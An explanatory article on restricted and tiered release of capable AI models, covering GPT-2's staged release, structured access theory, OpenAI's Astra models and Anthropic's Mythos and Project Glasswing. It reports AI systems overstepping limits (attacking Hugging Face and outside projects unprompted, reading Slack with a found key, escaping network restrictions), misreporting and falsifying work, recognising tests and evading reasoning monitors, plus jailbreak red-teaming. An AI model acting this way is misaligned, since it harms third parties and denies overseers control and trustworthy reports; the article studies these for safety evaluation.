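# Restricted and tiered release of highly capable AI models

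## What restricted release is and how it developed

Restricted release means giving only selected users access to an AI model or some of its abilities. In 2026 two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, restricted access to models because they thought the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws was too dangerous to make available to everyone. Anthropic also restricted access to abilities in biology.

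OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, a post of 7 May 2026, demonstrates how the response to a request can depend on the user's level of access. The request pointed GPT-5.5, then the company's newest general model, to a publicly documented flaw in widely used web software and asked for a proof-of-concept exploit with written instructions. An exploit is code or a method that uses a software flaw to make a system do what it should not. A proof of concept is a bare version of one, which security teams use to check that a repair holds. An ordinary user got either a notice that the system had flagged the chat for possible cybersecurity risk or a reply declining to write the exploit and offering a version scanner and detection rules instead. A user whom OpenAI had vetted got the exploit, the instructions, and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on.

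The request was worded the same way each time, and only OpenAI's knowledge of the person had changed. Such a request is called dual-use because it could serve legitimate work or cause harm, depending on who makes it. The flaw in the example was already public and had a fix, which limits what an attacker could do with it. A zero-day, a software flaw that the maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed, is more serious. By November 2026, models on general sale could find and exploit zero-days. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes a test by the security firm Irregular in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems, one of which let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system.

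OpenAI's post also showed a second request, to run the exploit against a live server. GPT-5.5 refused this even for the vetted user, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant open to a still smaller group, carried it out. OpenAI said it had trained this variant mainly to be more permissive on security tasks and did not intend it to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. So in May 2026 the levels differed mainly in what they permitted. OpenAI chose both examples itself, and they illustrate how the levels should behave but do not show how often real requests are accepted or refused.

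The two answers an ordinary user could get come from different mechanisms. The notice comes from a safety classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests and outputs and blocks those it flags as risky. The reply that declines is a trained refusal, which the model learned in training and would still give if the classifier were switched off. Some developers add a fallback, which passes a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it sent requests caught by its classifiers to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, and told users about the switch. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 would produce some false positives, which are harmless requests blocked by a safeguard. It said that its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, a figure that includes both correct and mistaken blocks.

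### The range of designs

A developer can publish a finished model in full, as the research collective EleutherAI did with its language model GPT-J. Anyone can download its weights (the numbers a model learns in training, also called parameters), code and training data. At the other extreme, a developer can announce a model and let nobody outside use it, as Google did with its image generator Imagen and DeepMind did with its language model Gopher. Both examples come from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), a survey of how developers released generative AI systems between 2018 and 2022. Withholding can also be temporary. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, a month after pausing it under its own safety rules, according to *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

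Most people now encounter designs between these extremes. In a public release with safeguards, anyone may sign up, and the same classifiers and trained refusals apply to every user, as with GPT-5.5 in its default form. A developer can also release one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic lifts the cyber safeguards from Mythos and gives it only to organisations it has approved. A still stricter design gives access only to chosen partners. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing.

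A model family can move along this range quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was selling a public version less than three months after calling existing safeguards insufficient for such a model. Developers can also combine designs. OpenAI's arrangement for GPT-5.5 had a public level, a level with looser safeguards for vetted defenders, and the permissive variant for a few. This is tiered access, in which a model or model family has several levels of access, each with its own safeguards and entry conditions. A trusted access programme, such as Trusted Access for Cyber, is a scheme in which the developer vets users and gives those it approves looser safeguards or a restricted model.

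### Staging, tiering and scarcity

Staged release widens access over time, so a person shut out today gets in later without proving anything. Tiering by user grants access based on evidence of identity and purpose, so waiting does not help. People who cannot use a model often assume the reason is safety, but they are sometimes wrong, because a shortage of computing capacity or a high price can keep people out just as effectively.

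Anthropic's June launch combined all of these. The company released Mythos 5 to vetted partners (tiering) and said it would steadily widen that group (staging). Because computing capacity was short, it also planned to include Fable 5, the version it considered safe for everybody, in subscription plans only until 22 June. After that, subscribers would need to buy usage credits to use the model until the company had enough capacity to restore it to their plans. Customers who paid by use through the API (the interface through which other software calls a model) faced no such limit.

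Price did little to restrict access in 2026. Mythos 5 cost the same as Fable 5, at $10 per million tokens (the units of text by which developers charge) of input and $50 per million of output. In November, Anthropic's product page for the restricted model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, listed prices of $8 and $40, the same as for the public Fable 5.2. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) noted that OpenAI had set the same price for GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker with a budget could therefore afford any of these models, so whatever protection the restriction gives has to come from the vetting and the safeguards. Mythos Preview was a partial exception, at more than twice the price of Mythos 5, but Anthropic also chose who could buy it.

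The motives for restricting a model's release are harder to tell apart than the mechanisms. Shevlane (2022) observed in *Structured Access* that OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons for its 2020 decision to offer its GPT-3 models only through an API to approved users.

### Why the developer has to host the model

Every restriction in the May demonstration depends on GPT-5.5 staying on computers that OpenAI controls. If OpenAI had let people download the model, a user could run it without a classifier, retrain it until it stopped refusing requests, and pass the result to anyone. OpenAI could not check logins, record requests, or take the model back.

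Shevlane worked out the reasoning behind this. A trained model is both a file that people can copy and inspect and a tool that they can use. A developer who hosts the model can let people use it without giving them the file. He compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. He divides the necessary controls into two kinds. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model, or building another, to escape the use controls. Use controls achieve little without this second kind, because a user who has the file can edit out the restrictions.

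Shevlane doubts that a developer can publish part of a model and hold back the dangerous part. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive outputs, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either could not get it to write anything or found substitute code online and had the whole system. Shevlane writes that "how to" information has "no sweet spot" at which the recipient knows enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones.

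Engineers have tried to protect models that run on the user's own machine. Some encrypt the weights so that the model works only with a secret key, while others make the weights so sensitive to change that any further training ruins the model. Shevlane reviewed these methods and still called control over locally run software "an uphill struggle". Developers can also vet the people who may download a model. Solaiman considers this unreliable because an approved user can share the files or the password, though she grants that it still makes access harder. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

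Restricted release is therefore impossible once a developer has published an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. A licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer cannot see or stop breaches. If open-weight models become as capable as restricted hosted models, there will be much less reason to restrict the hosted ones.

A hosted model's abilities can also be copied through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. This requires no access to the model file. Shevlane suggested limiting the number of queries per user. By June 2026, Anthropic was using classifiers on Fable 5 to screen for distillation attempts and redirect them to the weaker Opus 4.8.

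### GPT-2 and the first staged release

The best-known early case of restricted release is GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which would now count as tiny. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and said it would publish only a much smaller version, withholding the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It said it feared that people would use such models to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", including misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that other groups could reproduce the model, but wanted to limit how many did so at first and give researchers time to discuss what publication rules the field should have.

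OpenAI released the larger versions in steps, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion in November. The smallest, released in February, had 124 million. OpenAI's early posts give slightly lower counts for the three smaller sizes. In May OpenAI named the method and said its purpose was to let people assess each model and its effects before the next one came out. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's longer report, describes the intervals as time for weighing risks and benefits as the models grew. Before the full model was released, four research institutions examined it under agreement with OpenAI, so the release was also tiered to a small degree.

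The results were mixed. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had judged GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, though a person had picked the GPT-2 samples. It had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. By November researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, by doing so themselves for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. But in a Cornell University survey, people rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version, 6.91 against 6.72 out of 10, and this small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

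OpenAI wrote in November that it had seen "no strong evidence" of actual misuse so far, but that it could not be aware of all threats. It had not yet published the largest model, so this finding covered only the smaller ones. Nine months without strong evidence of misuse also doesn't show whether the full model was harmless or the delay had helped, since either would explain it. Replication weakens the case for the delay, because the ability was spreading anyway.

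Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the initial reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative, because they thought the model was nothing special and OpenAI had no good reason to withhold it. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned the fanfare. His own institute had staged the release of its model Grover. GPT-2's staged release worked better as a precedent than as a protection, and Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended it as a precedent. He argued that a field with no past cases of careful release has to create some.

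### Structured access and the gradient of release

Shevlane's chapter set out the theory behind the later practice. He defines structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user that prevents harmful use and stops the user from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system. GPT-2's release does not meet this definition, because the smaller published versions were worse at everything, including harmless uses, and anyone who downloaded one could alter it freely. Shevlane classes it as selective disclosure and names the GPT-3 API as an early true example of structured access. OpenAI allowed some applications of the API, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case, and it could watch for breaches and cut users off. Shevlane also foresaw tiered access for different kinds of user, four years before the releases of 2026.

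One objection to restricted release is that it lets developers, who have products to sell, decide who gets what access. Shevlane accepts this concern and replies that governments or independent bodies could set the access rules. His argument that open release would not spread power either is less persuasive. He says that giving everyone a technology leaves each person free to use it but with no say over how others do, and that wide availability often favours people who are already powerful. Selling handcuffs to everyone, in his example, would not give everyone the power of arrest. This may be true of surveillance tools, but it applies poorly to software defence, where a small firm with a capable model can repair its own code without anyone's authority.

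A year later, Solaiman arranged the options on a gradient of six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through the cloud or an API, downloadable, and fully open. More open releases make outside research and auditing easier but misuse harder to control. Separately, a developer can gate a release at several of these levels by selecting who may use it. Solaiman found that large companies' language models had become more closed since GPT-2, which she saw as reflecting both caution and a concentration of power.

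### The releases of 2026

The 2026 releases mostly restrict particular subjects rather than withholding a larger model, as GPT-2's staged release did, so the public can use a leading model for nearly everything but faces restrictions in cybersecurity or biology. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again presents one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. OpenAI has begun to depart from this pattern. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, relaying the security news site CyberScoop, quotes the company's claim that GPT-6 Cyber beats GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks, even where Astra does not refuse. If the claim holds, the restricted model is now more capable in its field as well as more permissive, which was not true of GPT-5.5-Cyber in May.

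Access terms can change within weeks, so the table gives the terms at each release. Anthropic temporarily suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their launch, and released two intermediate models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, before November.

| Date (2026) | Model | Who could use it at release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | A limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers | Anthropic |
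| Late April | GPT-5.5 | General users with standard safeguards; vetted defenders with looser ones | OpenAI |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defenders of critical infrastructure, in a limited preview | OpenAI |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | General users, with safeguards | Anthropic |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Project Glasswing partners; selected biology researchers to follow | Anthropic |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra | Paying users, with refusals of some cyber requests | Fadilpašić; The Vanguard USA |
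| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | A limited number of customers in Daybreak Red, OpenAI's programme for offensive security testing | The Vanguard USA |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | General users, with safeguards | Anthropic |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Organisations approved through Anthropic's cyber and life-sciences verification programmes | Anthropic |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Paying ChatGPT users and API customers, with stricter default cyber limits than GPT-6 Astra | Willison; Infobae |

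## How a laboratory decides that a model needs restricted access

OpenAI and Anthropic follow roughly the same sequence of steps to decide whether to restrict a model. They test what it can do with its safeguards removed or loosened, compare the result with a threshold, judge whether their safeguards are strong enough for a model at that level, and then choose who gets which version. GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example because OpenAI published statements during the process.

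### The Critical threshold

OpenAI's thresholds come from its Preparedness Framework, a policy it first published in December 2023. The framework has two levels, High and Critical, for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, OpenAI rates a model High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and later placed GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, at the same level.

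OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two conditions for rating a model Critical, either of which is enough. The first is that the model can, without human help, find zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems in real use and write working exploits for them. The second is that, given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against hardened targets. Hardened systems are those with added defences against attack.

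OpenAI published that post on 7 August 2026 to say it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. That was enough for it to pause internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, restrict network and tool access, and begin monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the threshold, making it the first model the company had placed at this level.

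### The evidence on Astra

Developers loosen the safeguards for these tests because refusals can hide a model's ability. In one biology example from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 63% on a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, below the experts' 80%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The model's real ability lies between the two figures. For its most sensitive biology tests, OpenAI therefore uses a "helpful-only" version of the model. The cyber results it published on 1 September came from Astra with the looser safeguards meant for vetted defenders. OpenAI still treats all such results as a lower bound, since better prompting or longer runs could reveal greater ability.

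Astra's most striking cyber score turned out to be weak evidence. ExploitBench is a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives a description of each flaw and its fix, and has to build an exploit. It gets full marks if any one of five attempts ends with the model running code of its choice. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, but in one task it failed to exploit the intended flaw and instead recalled and exploited a different published one. OpenAI concluded that Astra's exposure to historical flaws might have inflated the score, a problem researchers call contamination.

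OpenAI built a replacement set of 20 high-severity V8 flaws that had become public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra took control of the program far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while producing much less output. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

Tests led by OpenAI's security experts matched the wording of the threshold most closely. The experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating-system kernel, standard research tools, and up to 64 subagents. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer. The experts then realised that this build lacked some of the defences in the public version, so they asked Astra to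 adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the kernel test, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

Irregular, the outside security firm, got more modest results. In its tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of its solutions used zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the "Elite" class. The Critical threshold requires exploits in "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI has described only two in any detail. It also requires that there be no human intervention, but a person had to notice that the first browser build was too easy. On the public evidence, OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell just short of Critical, but it chose the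 more cautious reading.

### From the rating to a release

OpenAI can release a model rated Critical only if it judges that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. For Astra, OpenAI had in mind very large harms, such as an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, or an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars.

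OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of prompts written to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. These figures measure trained refusals alone, so the classifiers would have to catch the remaining 8.5%. When OpenAI tried older jailbreaks against the model and its safeguards together, none produced an exploit that met ExploitBench's criteria. OpenAI also searched for new jailbreaks, found some that got the model to help with exploits, and added protections against them. These results show that Astra's safeguards were better than its predecessor's, but it's much harder to say whether they were sufficient, because OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would have been too low.

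OpenAI then chose a tiered release. Ordinary users would get Astra with strict cyber limits, while a small group of testers would get its advanced security abilities. Vetted defenders would get those abilities later through Daybreak Blue, a level of OpenAI's trusted access programme. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that the testers protect critical infrastructure and include the US government. The release began on 3 September with some cybersecurity customers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Other paying customers got access later, except those on the cheapest plan.

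OpenAI released Astra twenty-seven days after the "cannot rule out" statement, but the threshold did not cause the whole delay. In July, models that OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back a large training run for a future version until 28 August. A spokesperson told Forlini that Astra was late partly because of this pause and partly because the company then spent extra time on safety.

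### Why Anthropic blocked most biology

Anthropic faced a similar decision about biology when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and it chose a much broader restriction. It had long used classifiers to block a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it doubted that this was still enough because it worried that well-resourced attackers would seek help with highly risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work.

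A narrow block works against a novice who wants to make a known weapon, because he has to ask about that weapon. It works less well against a team of experts developing something new, who can ask for help with ordinary research steps that look like medical research. Anthropic's thresholds follow a similar division, with CB-1 covering help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 covering help with novel ones. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2. It acknowledged, however, that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so it restricted most biology anyway.

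In one test, Anthropic asked its models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated virus, a harmless virus that gene therapies often use to carry genes into cells. The test used unpublished data from Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic's Mythos-class models, which it had not trained for the task, beat AI systems built specifically for work on proteins. Deciding whether to restrict access is hard because drug developers need this ability, but someone designing a dangerous virus might need it too.

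OpenAI gave Astra a similar test, also from Dyno. Astra scored 0.528, where 1 would be a perfect ranking of the variants. This was above a specialised protein model's 0.288 but below OpenAI's provisional warning level of 0.600. Astra also stayed below the warning level on three other new tests, so OpenAI rated it High rather than Critical in biology. High means helping novices create known threats, while Critical includes helping experts develop new ones. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra still answered 95.3% of harmless biology requests with its safeguards on. Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Opus 4.8.

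The two companies had seen their models do well on much the same task, but they released them very differently. Speed partly explains the difference. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, even if the safeguards were too broad, and that it hoped to narrow them later. The size of a restriction is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, because it also depends on how precise the developer's classifiers are at launch.

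### Misuse and unauthorised action

Vetting and refusals deal with misuse, in which a person uses the model to do harm. A model can also do harm that nobody asked for, as happened at Hugging Face. OpenAI treats this as a separate risk, which it calls unauthorised action. Checking a customer's identity does little to prevent it, because even an honest engineer's AI agent can exceed its instructions. It can also happen inside the laboratory before the model has customers. The main defences are training the model to stay within its instructions and monitoring it closely enough to stop it when it exceeds them.

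OpenAI built a test based on the July attack. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the benchmark its models had been working on at the time, and planted an easier target, which the model had no permission to attack, in the surrounding system. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55% of runs, and Astra never did. Six days after release, OpenAI added a note that this result did not show Astra would respect every limit in real use.

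The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had already tested Astra on difficult simulated security challenges in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the challenge and attacked outside software projects, for example by using fake identities to get malicious code accepted. It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often suspected that the setting was simulated, so AISI could not tell whether it would behave this way in a real one.

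Unauthorised action can also arise in everyday work, even when nobody involved has bad intentions. OpenAI had Astra redo parts of 54,218 employee coding tasks in simulation, and its monitor raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such cases were rare. In one, the user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra found a service's secret key and used it to read messages on Slack, the workplace chat system, without asking.

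### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month OpenAI withheld a model because of this kind of behaviour. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points, though it had improved in other ways.

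OpenAI wanted a model that would keep working when a task became difficult, but a more persistent model is also more likely to push past a limit. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Jain called this a trade-off. Restricting GPT-6.1 Astra to vetted customers would not have helped, because the model they received would have had the same tendency to push past limits.

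A separate incident on 20 September involved a different model from the one that was shelved. An agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training and other work with its most capable models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported in November that training had only recently resumed, after OpenAI cut off the models' internet access.

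OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the AI commentator thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had therefore returned to roughly the standard of GPT-6 Astra, which it had released in September, but with a weakness that resembles a reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. These findings compare the new model with GPT-6 Astra, so they do not show how much it improved on GPT-6.1 Astra.

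Other changes made the model harder to supervise. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, since a model that recognises tests can behave better in them than elsewhere. I only partly agree, because we can't tell from the scores how often this happens, but they clearly deserve less trust than before. OpenAI also increased its monitoring and rated the model High for AI self-improvement, the first time it had given that rating to a model it released.

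### What outsiders could check

The weakness of this process is that the developer writes the threshold, runs most of the tests, decides whether its own safeguards are good enough, and earns money from the release. Forlini reported that OpenAI regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient in the same post, two days before release, which left outsiders almost no time to dispute either claim.

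OpenAI's record is better than these incentives would suggest. It gave Astra the higher rating when the evidence left room for the lower one, and it accepted weeks of delay. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence because OpenAI had a business reason to make it. Customers do not want a model that ignores their instructions and misreports its work. Deciding whether to hold back a model that customers love and that endangers only other people would be a harder test.

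Outside testers examined Astra before release, but with limited time and access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days and could see the model's reasoning on only two of them. It caught Astra falsifying data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in more than 40% of samples, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. AISI did not have time to complete its tests of how well monitors would catch Astra misbehaving when it was working as an agent.

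Four private firms tried to break OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI let them see which layer had blocked each attempt, which ordinary attackers cannot see. None found a jailbreak that unlocked forbidden help and left the model capable enough for the jailbreak to count as serious. Anthropic's outside testers came closer with Fable 5. A public bounty produced no universal jailbreak (one that works across many kinds of request) in over 1,000 hours of testing, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Anthropic released the model anyway. It argued that it probably could not prevent every universal jailbreak, and said it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone used them widely.

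These testers could inform the decision but had no power to stop a release, and some of the evidence became public only after the release. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a test with the cyber safeguards switched off, appeared on 1 December, two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale. The institute had expected no model released in 2026 to break into its simulated company network, but GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported.

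## Releasing a model only to chosen organisations

The strictest way to release a model is to choose its users one organisation at a time. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 along with Project Glasswing, a scheme in which selected organisations would use the model to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that it had decided not to make the model generally available because of a "large increase in capabilities".

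According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article by the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, the model's skill at attacking software came from general training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously, not from training on security tasks. Anthropic therefore could not simply leave the skill out. It could have blocked dangerous requests instead, but it did not yet think its safeguards were good enough for this model, and planned to try new ones on a less capable Opus model first.

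### Partners and terms

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Most of these organisations write code that many others run. When Apple fixes a flaw in its operating system, the fix protects everyone who installs the update, so a few well-chosen partners can protect many computers.

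Partners could use the model on their own systems and on open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic expected them to search code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing their source code, and run penetration tests, which are authorised attacks to find a system's weak points. It asked partners to share lessons with each other where they could, and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

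Anthropic paid for most of the early work. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source organisations, whose volunteers would have to deal with many of the model's findings.

Anthropic monitored its partners' use of the model but left out the usual blocking, so exchanges flagged by a classifier still went ahead. *Section 3: Cyber*, a summary of the system card's cybersecurity chapter, explains that the classifiers distinguished ordinary dual-use requests, such as looking for flaws, from high-risk ones, such as developing exploits. Defenders often need a working exploit to prove that a flaw matters, so blocking exploits would have stopped much of the project's intended work. Anthropic planned to block prohibited uses and most high-risk ones in later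 public models with strong cyber abilities.

When classifiers don't block requests, nearly all the protection depends on controlling who has access. *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026) reports that a small group in a private online forum gained unauthorised access on the day of the announcement. If Anthropic applied the partners' settings to that group too, no classifier would have blocked its requests.

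In late April the White House opposed a plan to add about 70 organisations. On 2 June, after further talks with the government, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150, for a total of around 200. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new partners are based in more than 15 countries and cover industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

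Anthropic also wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing had therefore reached at most about one in a thousand of them. A developer cannot choose that many users one by one, and in October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a larger programme that security teams apply to join.

### What the partners found

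Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) reported that partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. These are the top two grades on the scale security teams commonly use, which reflects how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much damage would follow. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several told Anthropic they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

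The partners counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic added up the results. It published few details, because describing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, and did not explain who had graded the flaws or whether anyone outside had checked them. The total is therefore a claim by the developer and its partners, although some individual results are more informative.

Mozilla's result is the best of these. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla knows its own code and fixed the flaws, so they were probably not false alarms. It may have searched harder the second time, which would explain some of the increase. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical in severity, and thought the model raised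 fewer false alarms than human testers.

Anthropic published much more about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects, whose results it counts separately from the partners' 10,000. The model flagged 23,019 flaws in those projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. The table tracks those 6,202 through the later stages.

| Stage, at 22 May 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws | Who made the judgement |
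|---|---|---|
| Reported by the model | 6,202 | Mythos Preview |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | Six outside security firms, and Anthropic in a few cases |
| Real flaws of any severity | 1,587 | The same checkers |
| Real and high or critical | 1,094 | The same checkers |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 530 | Maintainers or security firms where they had graded the flaw, otherwise the model |
| Patched | 75 | Anthropic, from public notices and its own scans |

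Of the findings people checked, 90.6% were real flaws, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws. This assumes that the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones, which may be wrong if the checkers started with the most convincing reports. The figure of 530 is also less certain than the 1,094, because some maintainers had asked for reports without waiting for outside checks. Anthropic sent them 1,129 such reports, 175 of which the model had graded as high or critical.

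A few months later, an outside check raised more doubts about severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings when the project was nearly five months old. He works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. Of the flaws graded by both the model and a maintainer, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. If the Glasswing partners relied on the model's grades, their count of 10,000 is probably too high by a similar margin.

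Garrity also questioned Anthropic's figure for the share of findings that were real, which by then was 91.4%. The ledger listed 247 findings as withdrawn or duplicate but only 202 as fixed. This comparison is unfair to the model, because a maintainer can reject a bad report much faster than anyone can repair a real flaw. The 247 made up about 9% of the 2,736 findings in the ledger, close to what Anthropic's figure implies, though maintainers could still reject some of the open reports. The findings in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, were much less accurate than average. Of the five, three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug, and one was a real security flaw.

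### The bottleneck after discovery

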